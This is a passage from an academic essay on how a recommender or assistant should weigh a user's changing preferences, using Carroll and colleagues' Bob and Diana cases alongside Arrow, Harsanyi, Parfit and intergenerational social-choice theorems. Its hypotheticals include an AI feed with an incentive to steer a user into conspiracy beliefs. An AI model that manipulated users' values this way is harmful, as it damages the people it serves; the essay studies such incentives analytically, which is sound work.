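Both of the new rules are meant to protect whichever Bob does worse, but they divide the steps equally only when the scores are rescaled. With the original scores they recommend 4 and 7. Carroll and colleagues report that in preliminary work they applied standard rules for combining several people's welfare to the selves of one person. These rules did not seem to avoid undesirable influence any better than the eight objectives they compare. They also expect minimising regret to fail, because it relies on comparisons between selves that one could always set up to favour manipulation.

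The rule gives each of Bob's two points of view five steps but does not say which five. The system could alternate, showing content at the first step, nothing at the second, and so on. The first item would influence natural Bob, so at the second step he would want content and get none. At each of the ten steps, the Bob who is present would get what he least wants, and his scores at the time would total −1,000. If the system showed nothing for five steps and content for the next five, they would total 350. Both plans have k = 5, so two judges who score every step alike would rate them equally. The rule divides the steps fairly between the two points of view but does not account for which Bob is present at each step.

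### Two Bobs, three Bobs or ten

The tie under the zero-one rule depends on there being one Bob of each kind. Suppose the feed can produce two influenced Bobs who differ only in their favourite conspiracy theory and score the system's actions identically. With equal weights for all three selves, the rescaled sum becomes

$$\frac{10-k}{10}+\frac{2k}{10}=1+\frac{k}{10}$$

and constant influence wins. If natural Bob had the near-twin instead, constant inaction would win. Making the worse-off self as well off as possible would still give k = 5, because a twin is never worse off than his brother. For a sum, a designer could let near-identical selves share one vote, but would then have to decide how alike they must be.

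Counting both Bobs in every course of events is itself a choice. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who would prefer to be single if married and married if single. He argues that what is prudent does not depend on how we would feel about a life if we did not lead it. On this view, influenced Bob's preferences should not count when evaluating a life of constant inaction, because he never exists in that life. Pettigrew's formula has the same effect, because it averages only over the selves who exist in each possible course of events.

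If we apply the formula to Bob, constant inaction is worth 100, since only natural Bob judges it. Under constant content both Bobs exist. Natural Bob gives the ten steps −1,000 and influenced Bob gives them 1,000, so with a weight of α for natural Bob they are worth

$$-1000\alpha+1000(1-\alpha)=1000-2000\alpha$$

The system chooses content if α is below 0.45. If each kind of Bob counts once, α is 0.5, so content is worth 0 and the system leaves him alone. If each step counts as a separate self, natural Bob is one of ten selves, so α is 0.1, content is worth 800 and the system influences him.

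Both methods give every self the same weight, but one counts a new self whenever Bob's values change and the other counts one at every step. Counting a self at every step gives the system more influence over the result because, as under real-time reward, the system decides how long each kind of Bob lasts. Counting each kind once avoids this in Bob's case, but only if all the influenced Bobs belong to one kind.

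The number of selves could be much larger under *perdurantism*, the view that people extend through time as well as space and have earlier and later parts. *Prudence and Perdurance* discusses the objection that, if this view is true, each person contains a great many shorter-lived beings who are enough like people to matter morally. Bob's ten steps contain 55 unbroken stretches of one step or more. Under constant content, 45 of them contain only influenced Bob and one contains only natural Bob. The philosophers who raise the objection treat such consequences as a reason to give up perdurantism, not as a guide to counting selves. But anyone who wants equal weights needs to know how many selves there are, which can't be determined from Bob's scores.

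### Selves that exaggerate

So far both Bobs have scored honestly. But any rule that adds up reported scores can lead to the spiral that Carroll and colleagues describe under real-time reward, in which each Bob adjusts his scores in response to the other's. Starting from the original scores, natural Bob could make constant inaction win by reporting −200 for content instead of −100, and influenced Bob could then reverse the result by reporting 120 instead of 100.

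Pettigrew thinks the selves in his theory cannot vote tactically, because the theory combines what they actually value, not what they say they value. He does consider a self that changes its own values to get its way. In his example, a man's first choice is to join the police and his second is to be a librarian, but both of his possible later selves would most like to be librarians. Under a points system based on rankings, librarian narrowly wins. If the man could make himself detest books, librarian would drop to the bottom of his present ranking and the police would win. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this, and does not think it would be a strong objection if they could.

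An assistant has to infer what Bob values from ratings, clicks and answers to questions, and a user who knows how it combines them can choose them to sway the result. The zero-one rule blocks the simplest trick, multiplying all of one's scores by ten, but not others. Suppose the feed could also show a sceptical documentary about conspiracy theories. On the rescaled scale, natural Bob values it at 0.4 and influenced Bob at 0.7, so it wins with a total of 1.1, against 1 each for inaction and conspiracy content. If natural Bob pretends to find the documentary as bad as the conspiracy content, its total drops to 0.7 and the other two options tie for first. A coin toss between them is worth 0.5 to him on average, more than the 0.4 he would get from the documentary.

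A self can also lose influence by caring about another self. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person's weights for other selves can be cleanly separated from their present utilities. Natural Bob's dislike of the content might already reflect how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist later. Suppose the scores he reports are half his own and half influenced Bob's, while influenced Bob reports only his own. An assistant that averages the two reports equally then gives natural Bob's own scores a quarter of the weight and influenced Bob's three quarters.

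Pettigrew's distinction between local and global utilities is meant to prevent this, because only local utilities go into the average. To use it, the assistant would have to ask natural Bob what he would want if no other self mattered. He may be able to answer that about tonight's videos, but it is much harder to answer about the person he wants to become. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it slightly less. That wish belongs to his present self, yet it concerns what a later self should value. In a review of the book, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that such higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages Pettigrew gives them before returning to them in a later chapter. If an assistant leaves Giang's wish out of the average, it treats him as content to be serious, but if it includes the wish, it may count the less serious Giang twice.

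## Bob and Diana: the same numbers, opposite verdicts

Every average of Bob's selves uses only their scores and leaves out what natural Bob and influenced Bob are like as people. Carroll and colleagues show why this matters with the case of Diana, who is tired and lies on her couch scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana scores inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100, while energised Diana scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100. Diana wants to be nudged even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

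Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so her decision problem becomes his if we replace "tired" with "natural", "energised" with "influenced" and the nudge with conspiracy content. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the feed to show Bob conspiracy content. If Diana starts out tired and Bob starts out natural, each of the five objectives treats the two cases alike, and so does ParetoUD.

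### The argument in six steps

Carroll and colleagues claim that even if there is one correct way to act in a normatively ambiguous case, the mathematical structure of the case may not be enough to identify it. We can set out their argument like this:

1. Renaming the cognitive states and actions turns Bob's case into Diana's without changing any score or probability.
2. An objective that depends only on this structure recommends corresponding actions in the two cases.
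3. The right thing to do for natural Bob is to leave him alone.
4. The right thing to do for tired Diana is to nudge her.
5. Leaving Bob alone corresponds to leaving Diana alone.
6. Therefore, no objective that depends only on structure recommends the right action in both cases.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. The verdict on Diana is the easiest to doubt, and Carroll and colleagues accept it only for the sake of argument. They rate leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess, because she may have every right not to be bothered. Someone who thinks the trainer must respect her refusal can treat both cases alike. So can a committed defender of real-time reward, who would influence both people.

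But the argument needs only one pair of cases that share a structure and call for different treatment, so it does not depend on Diana in particular. The child who hates piano lessons but grows up to value music could give the same scores as Diana, and many people who would leave Diana on her couch would still take the child to the lesson.

Another response is that the two cases look alike only because the model leaves something out. If it matters that conspiracy theories are false or that exercise is healthy, the designer should record these facts or ask people to score them. Carroll and colleagues agree that the argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but they reply that nobody can record everything that matters, and that a system could quite plausibly learn the same scores for cases we judge differently.

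Matching scores are especially easy to find if different selves' scores have no common scale. Suppose tired Diana had scored inaction at 2 and a nudge at −3. Multiplying both scores by 22 and subtracting 34 gives 10 and −100 and doesn't change how she ranks any two policies. We could also rescale energised Diana's scores to match influenced Bob's. Without a common scale, any two cases like these have the same structure if, in both, the first self wants inaction and the second wants influence.

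### Objectives that can tell the cases apart

The claim applies to objectives that depend only on a problem's structure, and a designer can use others. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that starts at random in either Bob's case or Diana's, and say that any choice of U(ξ) must go wrong in one of them. This is too strong if U can be any function of the trajectory, because the trajectory includes which cognitive states occurred. A designer could evaluate every trajectory in Bob's case with natural Bob's reward function, and every trajectory in Diana's case with energised Diana's. Over ten steps, the best policy would then show Bob nothing, for a total reward of 100, and nudge Diana at every step, for a total of 1,000.

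Carroll and colleagues say that a designer can easily write such a made-to-measure objective for simple examples. They worry about open-ended settings such as a social media feed, where anything shown may draw people towards or away from hobbies, travel plans or political parties. Nobody can write down in advance which self to trust in each case. This is a serious practical difficulty, but it does not show that there are no right answers. In fact, the argument works only if there are, since two of its premises are claims about what is right for Bob and for Diana.

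The argument also does not show that every rule favours some selves because of when they exist. Anyone who would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana sides with the earlier self in one case and the later self in the other, so their reason must be something about what natural Bob and energised Diana are like, not when they exist. To apply that reason to new cases, a designer needs a general account of it. Philosophers have proposed several that do not rely on any of the person's actual selves as judge.

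### What an ideal Diana would want

One proposal is to trust whatever the person would want under ideal conditions. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows and can vividly imagine everything, and whose reactions determine what is right. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for advanced AI called coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky had humanity as a whole in mind, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the idea can also apply to one person. They compare it to the thought that energised Diana better represents her "higher self".

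The proposal seems to distinguish the two cases. If influenced Bob learned which of his beliefs were false, he would probably lose his taste for the content. If tired Diana could vividly imagine how she would feel after a workout, she might ask for the nudge. A designer who relies on this must accept that the wishes of an idealised Diana who will never exist can overrule those of the real Diana on the couch. The designer also needs the idealised versions of a person's selves to agree.

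Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, doubts that they would. What someone would want with full information still depends on their personality and state of mind. Diana may know exactly how good the workout would feel and still be too tired to want it. A designer who stipulates that an ideal Diana is never tired is choosing energised Diana as the judge.

We could also tell each self how its attitudes would change. Bykvist thinks this would work for a bachelor who wants to marry only if he would be glad of it once married, because he would lose interest on learning that he wouldn't be. But someone who regards marriage as sacred may want to be married whatever they come to feel about it. People who want to be honest usually want this even for a future in which they have become dishonest. Personal ideals of this kind can still conflict when each self is fully informed.

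One can guarantee agreement by defining the ideal self as someone who knows what is truly worth wanting and cares only about that. Bykvist objects that this makes the ideal self an "idle wheel", because the facts about what is worth wanting already determine the answer.

Bob's case also depends on the content being false. Suppose the feed showed him only true stories about corporate crime, and these left him bitter and obsessed. Correcting his beliefs would no longer change what he wanted, but many people would still not want the feed to affect him this way.

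### Wanting to want to exercise

People also have preferences about their own preferences. Tired Diana may not want to exercise and still wish she did. According to Carroll and colleagues, the economist David George developed a theory of welfare in 2001 that uses these second-order preferences to judge changes in ordinary ones. If both Dianas would rather be someone who enjoys exercise, the trainer can nudge her towards a preference she already wishes she had, whereas natural Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist.

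This approach separates the cases by adding information that the original scores may have left out. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could express such preferences if one could infer the person's cognitive state from the state of the world. Suppose tired Diana adds b points to every step that leaves her energised. A nudge is then worth −100 + b to her and inaction is still worth 10, so she prefers the nudge if b is above 110. Energised Diana also wants the nudges, so the case is then no longer normatively ambiguous. Bob's case stays ambiguous because natural Bob would add no points for becoming influenced.

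If b is below 110, tired Diana wishes she were energised but still doesn't think the nudge is worth it. A trainer that nudges her anyway gives her second-order preference more weight than she does. A defender of second-order preferences would have to argue that they deserve this extra weight because they express who she really is. But Diana may wish she liked exercise only because years of fitness advertising have made her ashamed of resting, in which case her reluctance may express who she is better than her wish does.

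Second-order preferences can also change, and a third-order preference would then have to judge between the old ones and the new. According to Carroll and colleagues, George answers this regress by saying that most changes affect only first-order preferences. Even when second-order preferences change, we can still assess the person's welfare as long as the second-order preferences don't change in step with the first-order ones.

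This answer works better for Diana than for Bob. She can be too tired to exercise without changing her mind about the kind of person she wants to be. But influenced Bob may be proud that he has seen through the official story and glad that he is no longer so trusting. If so, his second-order preferences have changed along with his first-order ones, and we can't use the theory to decide which Bob to trust.

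### Goods that nobody has to want

A designer could stop relying on preferences. In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes two alternatives to the view that a life goes well when the person's desires are fulfilled. According to hedonism, how well a life goes depends on how pleasant the person's experiences are. According to an objective list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want them, such as knowledge or the development of their abilities.

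A hedonist can judge Bob's and Diana's cases differently only if their lives feel different. Exercise may make Diana cheerful while conspiracy theories make Bob anxious. But influenced Bob might enjoy the excitement and the new friends, in which case a hedonist would have to favour the feed. The scores do not settle this, because influenced Bob's score of 100 for an item of content measures how much he wants it, not how pleasant his day is.

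Hedonism also requires the designer to ignore anything that does not affect experience. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, gives the example of wanting one's daughters to be happy whether or not one ever knows about it. Natural Bob may likewise want not to be deceived, no matter how pleasant the deception. A hedonist can count Bob's distress at the thought of being deceived, but not the deception itself.

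An objective list that includes knowledge and health gives opposite verdicts on Bob and Diana, because the feed damages Bob's knowledge and the trainer improves Diana's health. The list also doesn't have to favour one temporal self. For example, a utility function that counts the steps at which Diana is in good health uses neither of her reward functions. But somebody has to write the list, and for a commercial trainer that will probably be the company selling it.

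The list may also contain things the person doesn't care about. Moreno (2025) notes in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* that some philosophers think a period of someone's life is good for them only if it resonates with them during that period. If Diana exercised every day, hated it and never came to like it, her life would not meet this condition, however healthy she became.

Some theories therefore require both that a thing is worthwhile and that the person endorses it. Energised Diana endorses something worthwhile and influenced Bob does not, so the two cases still get opposite verdicts. But Bykvist points out that if preferences are supposed to break ties between equally worthwhile options, we again need to know which self's preferences to use. In his example, a philosopher can teach at Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Diana's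 case may be such a tie, since rest is worthwhile too.

### Nagel, Parfit and the date of a judgment

An ideal observer or an objective list is supposed to let us judge Diana's life from outside it. Thomas Nagel and Parfit disagreed about whether a person's reasons allow this. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel argued that reasons are timeless. If I will have a reason to speak Italian on a trip next summer, I already have a reason to learn it, even if I don't care about the trip today. Otherwise I could have a reason now to bring about something I know I will later have a reason to prevent, which Nagel thought absurd.

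Parfit took more seriously the idea that reasons depend on what a person wants when acting. On the present-aim theory, people have most reason to do whatever best achieves their present aims. *Parfit's P* notes that this is a family of theories and that Parfit thought a critical version was best. On a critical version, some aims may be irrational no matter how strongly someone holds them, and others may be rationally required.

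On the simplest present-aim theory, energised Diana's enthusiasm gives tired Diana no reason to get up. On Nagel's view, it may already give her one, but her present wish to be left alone is also a reason, and the timelessness of reasons does not determine which is stronger. This problem does not arise for the trip to Italy, because the traveller has no competing wish to be unable to speak Italian. Bob's case is harder than Diana's because influenced Bob will have reasons to want the content only if the feed creates him.

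Parfit also used the present-aim theory to attack the traditional view that people should do whatever is best for themselves over their whole lives. As Rabinowicz (2016) explains, Parfit found it inconsistent that this view favours one person over others but does not favour the present over other times. He argued that we should be partial in both respects or in neither, and he chose neither.

A trainer that gives equal weight to all of Diana's selves and none to strangers seems to combine partiality and impartiality in the same way, but it favours Diana because it is her trainer, not because it is Diana. It also has no tiredness of its own to favour. Parfit's challenge is to explain why I should now be moved by what I will want later, and a third party doesn't face that challenge in the same form.

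Every judgment is still made at a particular time, as Parfit insisted. But a trainer that plans on Tuesday need not give Tuesday extra weight, just as an astronomer can calculate the planets' positions for every day of the year on one evening. An evaluation can therefore favour no time, which is the sense of "from no particular time" that a designer needs. The standard it should use is much less clear. Bricker (1980) argues in *Prudence* that whether someone led a prudent life depends on their own concept of the good, but this concept changes throughout life. An impartial judge still has to choose among Diana's standards, combine them or bring in another.

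*Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* also responds to Parfit's challenge, with a compromise. It argues that people often fail to recognise what they already care about, so they are sometimes justified in treating their future reasons as having authority now. This may fit Diana, who could care about her fitness while being too tired to feel it, though probably not natural Bob. But an assistant that appeals to what Diana "really" cares about can misjudge her, and the company behind a fitness trainer has an interest in concluding that she cares about fitness.

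### Which times a preference is about

McKerlie (2007), in *Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time, and Well-Being*, lists three common views about decisions that affect a time when our values will be different. We could take both sets of values into account, rely on our present values, or judge each time by the values we will hold then. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended a version of the last view, using labels that also apply to Bob and Diana.

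Hare classified preferences by when someone has them and which time they concern. A now-for-then preference is one I have now about a later time, and a then-for-then preference is one I will have at that later time about what happens then. Natural Bob's horror at the content he might watch next month is a now-for-then preference, and influenced Bob's enjoyment of it would be a then-for-then preference. Hare held that prudence requires us to satisfy, as far as possible, the preferences we have now about now and the ones we will have later about that later time, and that now-for-then preferences get no weight of their own.

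If we add up the scores at each step, this rule amounts to real-time reward, so it leads to influence in both cases.

An example from Rønnow-Rasmussen gives some support for leaving out the other preferences. Tom does not mind whether he sells the house he inherited from his parents. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but now mildly favours it. Her old preference was stronger, yet it seems wrong to frustrate her today for its sake. On the other hand, people want others to respect their deathbed wishes, which concern a time when they will have no preferences. Rønnow-Rasmussen concludes that giving past preferences no weight excludes too much and giving them full weight includes too much, and finds no solution that a utilitarian who counts only preferences could accept.

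Bykvist's rule in *Prudence for changing selves* is that only the self who leads a life should judge it, which is close to Hare's rule. His companion paper sets out the rule in a grid, and the table applies it to Bob and Diana over ten steps. For simplicity, the table treats each self as lasting for the whole of its own life, although under constant influence the first self is still there for one step.

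| Who judges | Life without influence | Life with constant influence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob or tired Diana | 100 | −1,000 |
| Influenced Bob or energised Diana | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Bykvist's rule uses only the diagonal from top left to bottom right, so it compares 100 with 1,000 and favours influence for both people. To support it, he describes someone with two possible lives who would hate both equally if they led the first, and love both equally if they led the second. This person would be indifferent between the lives in either case, but would obviously be better off in the second.

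Bykvist applies the rule only to preferences that are already rational, autonomous and authentic. A designer could use this restriction to separate the cases, by arguing that Bob's preferences after he is influenced don't meet it and Diana's after she is energised do. But then the rule about who judges which life plays no part in separating them, and the designer still needs a theory of what makes a preference authentic.

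Moreno criticises a later version of Bykvist's view, which concerns different times within one life. She argues that it seems attractive only because we confuse two kinds of attitude. Someone who loves grapes now but will dislike them in old age may still rate having them then highly. They probably mean only that they would enjoy some grapes now, and are happy to let their older self decide. Other attitudes are about the later time. If a young woman minds that she will own a certain ring when she is old, it is arbitrary to ignore this when we ask how well her life is going now.

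Moreno's distinction reveals a gap in the comparison between Bob and Diana, though she discusses neither. Carroll and colleagues say that natural Bob never wants to see the content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. They say only that tired Diana does not want nudges when she is tired. Yet her reward function gives −100 to every nudge, including those she would receive while energised. This implies that she also objects to her later self's workouts, an objection missing from the story.

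Suppose tired Diana objects only to nudges she receives while tired, and accepts energised Diana's scores for the rest. Over ten steps, constant nudging is then worth −100 + 900 = 800 to tired Diana, compared with 100 for being left alone. Both Dianas now rank constant nudging first, so her case is no longer normatively ambiguous. Its numbers also differ from Bob's.

Diana's numbers match Bob's again if we suppose that tired Diana is horrified at the thought of becoming someone who loves the gym. But a trainer that changed her anyway would look much more like Bob's feed, and fewer people would approve of it. So the change that makes the numbers match also weakens the reason for judging the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues' general claim could still hold for another pair of cases.

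## What the impossibility theorems prove about one person over time

Bob and Diana are two cases, and Carroll and colleagues' survey covers eight rules. The strong reading of the original claim is about every possible rule, so it needs a general proof. Several theorems from economics seem relevant. They show that, under certain conditions, a rule that combines the preferences of voters, generations or people with different degrees of patience must let one party decide. The question is whether the selves of one person meet those conditions.

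### Eight examples and a theorem about notation

Carroll and colleagues present their examples as proofs that each of the eight objectives can fail. One bad case is enough to refute the claim that an objective always behaves well, but they decide case by case which outcomes are bad, using judgments that aren't part of the model. Because the definition of an influence incentive is purely mathematical, one can prove that real-time reward creates such an incentive in Bob's case, but one can't prove within the model that Bob is worse off as a conspiracy theorist, or that a system which leaves Charlie alone is too cautious.

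They are also less critical of privileged reward, under which the designer picks one reward function as the correct one, than of the other seven objectives. They see nothing wrong with it if the chosen function leads to good behaviour. They point out that choosing well is difficult in complex settings, and that the chosen function may still reward something that changes the person, as Derek's did. Neither problem rules out a good choice.

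Theorem 2 in the paper proves that any utility function U(ξ) can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP whose state records the whole history. Over Bob's ten steps, this MDP has 1,023 states in which the system might have to act, compared with two in the original model. The theorem holds for a U that lets the first Bob judge everything, for one that averages both Bobs equally, and for one that gives every trajectory a score of zero. Because it holds for both partial and impartial objectives, it can't rule out impartial ones. It supports only the weak reading, on which every designer adopts some rule about whose evaluation counts.

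Theorem 2 does not apply directly to all eight objectives. ParetoUD and the ban on altering a person's development both put conditions on the policy as a whole, and a score for a single trajectory cannot in general express such conditions.

### Arrow's theorem with selves as voters

Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn several voters' rankings of the options into one overall ranking. Here the voters are a person's temporal selves. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule can meet all the conditions in the table. The table follows Greaves and Lederman's statement of the theorem in *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016).

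| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of the selves' rankings. |
| Ordering | The overall ranking compares every pair of options and never goes in a circle. |
| Weak Pareto | If every self prefers one option to another, the overall ranking puts it higher. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of two options depends only on how each self orders those two. |
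| Non-dictatorship | No single self's strict preferences always decide the result. |

If we label the selves by date, a dictator in Arrow's sense is the self at a particular date whose preferences decide every outcome, whatever those preferences are. Initial reward makes the initial self a dictator and meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Real-time and final reward depend on the size of the scores as well as the rankings. Dividing influenced Bob's scores by 20 made both objectives switch from conspiracy content to inaction, although neither Bob had changed his ranking of any two plans. Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone, so it can't show that these two objectives have a dictator.

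*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) also applies the theorem within one person, but treats social influences as the voters. A dictator would then be a single pattern of encouragement and discouragement that determines the person's choice in every situation.

Weak Pareto is hard to reject for the selves of one person, but unrestricted domain is easier to doubt. A rule made only for Alice has to handle just the selves she could have. A designer, however, writes one objective for all users before meeting any of them, so that objective has to handle many combinations of rankings, though perhaps not all, because the selves of one person usually have a lot in common. Suppose, for example, that the only question is how many conspiracy items Bob sees each day, and each of his selves likes a number less the further it is from that self's favourite.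 With an odd number of selves, majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, and the median self's favourite wins.

Choices between plans that extend over time are less orderly. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes three voters who differ only in patience, meaning the discount factor they apply to each period of delay. The table fills in their example with numbers for three ways of spreading a benefit over three days.

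| Voter's discount factor | Even plan (10, 10, 10) | Late plan (11, 4, 16) | Early plan (12, 4, 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 17 | 17.25 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 | 29 |

Two of the three voters prefer the early plan to the late one, two prefer the late plan to the even one, and two prefer the even plan to the early one. If Alice had three selves like these, a majority vote among them would give her assistant no consistent instructions, even though they want the same things.

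### When strength of preference counts

Arrow's conditions ignore how strongly each self prefers one option to another. Natural Bob's preference for inaction counts the same whether he finds conspiracy content slightly dull or unbearable. According to *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), more rules become available if we can say that one party is worse off than another, or that one gains more from a change than another does. A designer who can compare how well off the selves are can help the worst-off one, and a designer who can compare their gains can maximise their total welfare. Neither rule depends on when a self exists.

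Replacing rankings with numbers is not enough. As Greaves and Lederman explain, Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that numbers add nothing if each self has its own arbitrary scale and the rule still satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Natural Bob's 10 for inaction and −100 for content could just as well be 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 999. From these two options alone, we can tell that he prefers inaction, but not how strongly. To tell how strongly, we would need to compare them with a third option, which independence doesn't allow. The zero-one rule violates independence, which is why adding an item that no sensible system would show changed how it ranked the other two.

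John Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums is more encouraging. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states it for policies. Suppose that each party's preferences, including those about gambles, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the overall preference does too. Suppose also that the overall preference is indifferent between two options whenever every party is. Then the overall value of any option p has the form

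$$V_\Sigma(p)=c+\sum_i w_i V_i(p)$$

where V<sub>i</sub> is party i's expected utility, w<sub>i</sub> is its weight and c is a constant. The weights can all be equal, so these conditions don't force anyone to be a dictator.

In Bob's case, let natural Bob's weight be w and influenced Bob's 1 − w. Compared with a step of inaction, each step of content changes the weighted total by 200 − 310w. The system should therefore always show content if w is below about 0.65 and never show it if w is higher. Either way, one Bob gets exactly the policy he wants. But unless his weight is 1, he isn't a dictator in Arrow's sense, because the other Bob would get his way if his preference were sufficiently stronger.

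The theorem doesn't determine which weights are fair, and "equal weights" has no meaning until the selves share a scale. Pitis also notes that the theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities. Natural Bob and influenced Bob may well disagree about those, since one of them believes the conspiracy theories.

Greaves and Lederman examine a well-known proposal for comparing different people on a common scale. It uses extended preferences, which are preferences about being a certain person in a certain situation, such as being Agnes while she eats meat rather than Brandon while he does. One could apply the proposal to one person's temporal selves. If both Bobs agreed that it is better to be natural Bob without the content than influenced Bob with it, their agreement would provide a comparison between the two selves. But they would probably disagree, and someone would then have to combine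 their extended preferences, which is the kind of problem Arrow studied.

Greaves and Lederman think several of Arrow's conditions are too strict for this purpose, so they relax them. The overall ranking no longer has to compare every pair of options, and the rule has to handle only a reasonably varied set of preferences. They also replace non-dictatorship with a requirement to treat everyone alike. Under this requirement, Annie's preferences may still count for more in judging how her own life goes, provided that Ben's count for more in the same way in judging his. A similar condition for temporal selves would allow each self extra say over its own time without favouring any date.

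They prove that even under these weaker conditions, every individual must have a veto over every pair of options in the set, and they call such a rule spineless. For example, one person who sincerely thought education harmful could prevent the rule from ranking a well-educated life above an otherwise identical one with less education. Both ParetoUD and Bernheim and Rangel's criterion have a similar weakness, and this theorem suggests that giving up a complete ranking will not fix it.

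Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up independence instead. They know of no good argument for it when the question is how well off people are. In voting theory, some defend it because rules that violate it can be manipulated, and that defence applies to some extent to an assistant that infers Bob's values from his clicks. Greaves and Lederman suggest adapting the Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the overall ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the individual rankings. They do not offer a finished rule, and they believe the extended-preference approach fails for other reasons.

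### Moving every outcome up one place

Some later theorems identify the dictator, which Arrow's theorem doesn't do, by adding a condition about time. *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2010) describes and extends the best-known ones. These theorems concern plans that give one outcome to each generation in an endless series. With infinitely many voters, Arrow's conditions alone don't force a dictatorship, although nobody can write down a non-dictatorial rule explicitly.

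In 1978 the economists Ferejohn and Page added a condition called stationarity to Arrow's conditions. If two plans begin with the same outcome, removing it and moving every later outcome one period earlier must not change which plan ranks higher. They proved that the first generation is the dictator under any rule that satisfies all these conditions. Stationarity singles out the first generation because it applies only to removing periods from the beginning. Two years later, Packel proved that no rule satisfies all these conditions.

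Bossert and Suzumura strengthen Packel's result with a proof that needs only two outcomes, A and B. Odd-numbered generations prefer B in their own period, and even-numbered generations prefer A in theirs. If two plans give the first generation the same outcome, that generation prefers the plan with B in the third period.

| Plan | Outcomes in order |
|---|---|
| P | A, B, A, B, A, … |
| Q | B, A, B, A, B, … |
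| S | A, A, B, A, B, … |

Every generation prefers S to P, so the rule must rank S above P. Both plans begin with A, and removing A turns S into P and P into Q. By stationarity, the rule must therefore rank P above Q. But every generation prefers Q to P, because each gets what it wants under Q and none does under P.

Bossert and Suzumura object that stationarity moves the outcomes but not the generations, so the first generation's preferences still count after its own period has gone. They propose removing its preferences along with its outcome, and assume each generation cares only about its own period. Together with Arrow's other requirements and a condition about indifference, these leave only one rule, chronological dictatorship, in which the first generation decides, the second decides only if the first is indifferent, and so on.

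The chronological dictatorship in Ferejohn and Page's theorem is closer to myopic reward than to initial reward. The first generation cares only about the first period, so it decides what happens then and leaves the next period to the second generation. The theorem therefore doesn't show that initial reward follows from general principles, even though the first generation has much the same authority as the first self under initial reward.

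These theorems don't fit a life of limited length. An endless plan is still endless without its first period, so one rule can rank both versions. Without its first step, Bob's ten-step plan has only nine, and nothing requires a designer to rank nine-step plans the same way as ten-step plans. Bob's selves also care about each other's steps, not only their own.

### Different degrees of patience

Jackson and Yariv's main theorem is about people who share one stream of benefits but have different discount factors, and it holds even if the future is finite. They call an overall utility function time consistent if it ranks two streams the same way after both are postponed equally, and if periods in which the streams are identical don't affect the ranking. They prove that if such a function also respects unanimous preferences, it must use one member's discount factor. If no two members have the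 same discount factor, that member's preferences alone determine the ranking.

Their example is a couple, Constantine and Patience, who have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and choose whichever option has the higher total value to the two of them. Ten units today are worth 20 in total and 15 units tomorrow are worth 19.5, so they choose the ten. If both options are postponed by a day, the totals become 13 and 13.35, and they choose the 15. The couple's choice reverses even though each partner still prefers the same option as before.

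An average discount factor works if there are only two periods, but the impossibility proof covers any number from five upwards, so it applies to a finite life. Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants favoured the present in the way the couple does, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. Tokens of different colours stood for different dates, so the experiment measured how people combine preferences, not how they behave when they have to wait.

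Milgrom (2024), in *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem*, completed a similar theorem about environmental policy that Arrow described in the last week of his life. A policy assigns an action to each state of the world. The theorem requires only that the policy be efficient, meaning that no alternative, including a random mixture of policies, is at least as good for everyone and better for someone in any state. Milgrom proves that if no two parties have the same discount factor and any state can follow any other, every efficient policy is some party's favourite.

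Suppose there are two parties, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8. Any efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their values, and we can suppose that the weights are equal at the start. From today's point of view, a benefit t periods away is worth 0.9<sup>t</sup> of its value to the patient party and 0.8<sup>t</sup> to the impatient one. For the part of the plan that begins t periods from now, the patient party's relative weight has therefore grown by a factor of (0.9/0.8)<sup>t</sup>:

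$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^{10}\approx 3.2 \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^{20}\approx 10.5$$

But the policy must take the same action whenever it meets the same state, whatever the date. A policy that is best when the weights are equal must therefore also be best when they are 3.2 to 1, 10.5 to 1 and so on. As t grows, the impatient party's share of the weight approaches zero, so the policy must be the one the patient party likes best.

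*Temptation and self-control for the impure benevolent planner* (Hayashi, Kiguchi and Takeoka, 2023) gives an example of this shift. A planner divides one unit of a good between two people every day, and each person values a share at its logarithm. One person has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.8. The plan with the highest total discounted value gives each person half on the first day, but gives the more patient person 76% on the eleventh day and 91% on the twenty-first. If the planner starts again on the eleventh day, the new plan gives each person half that day.

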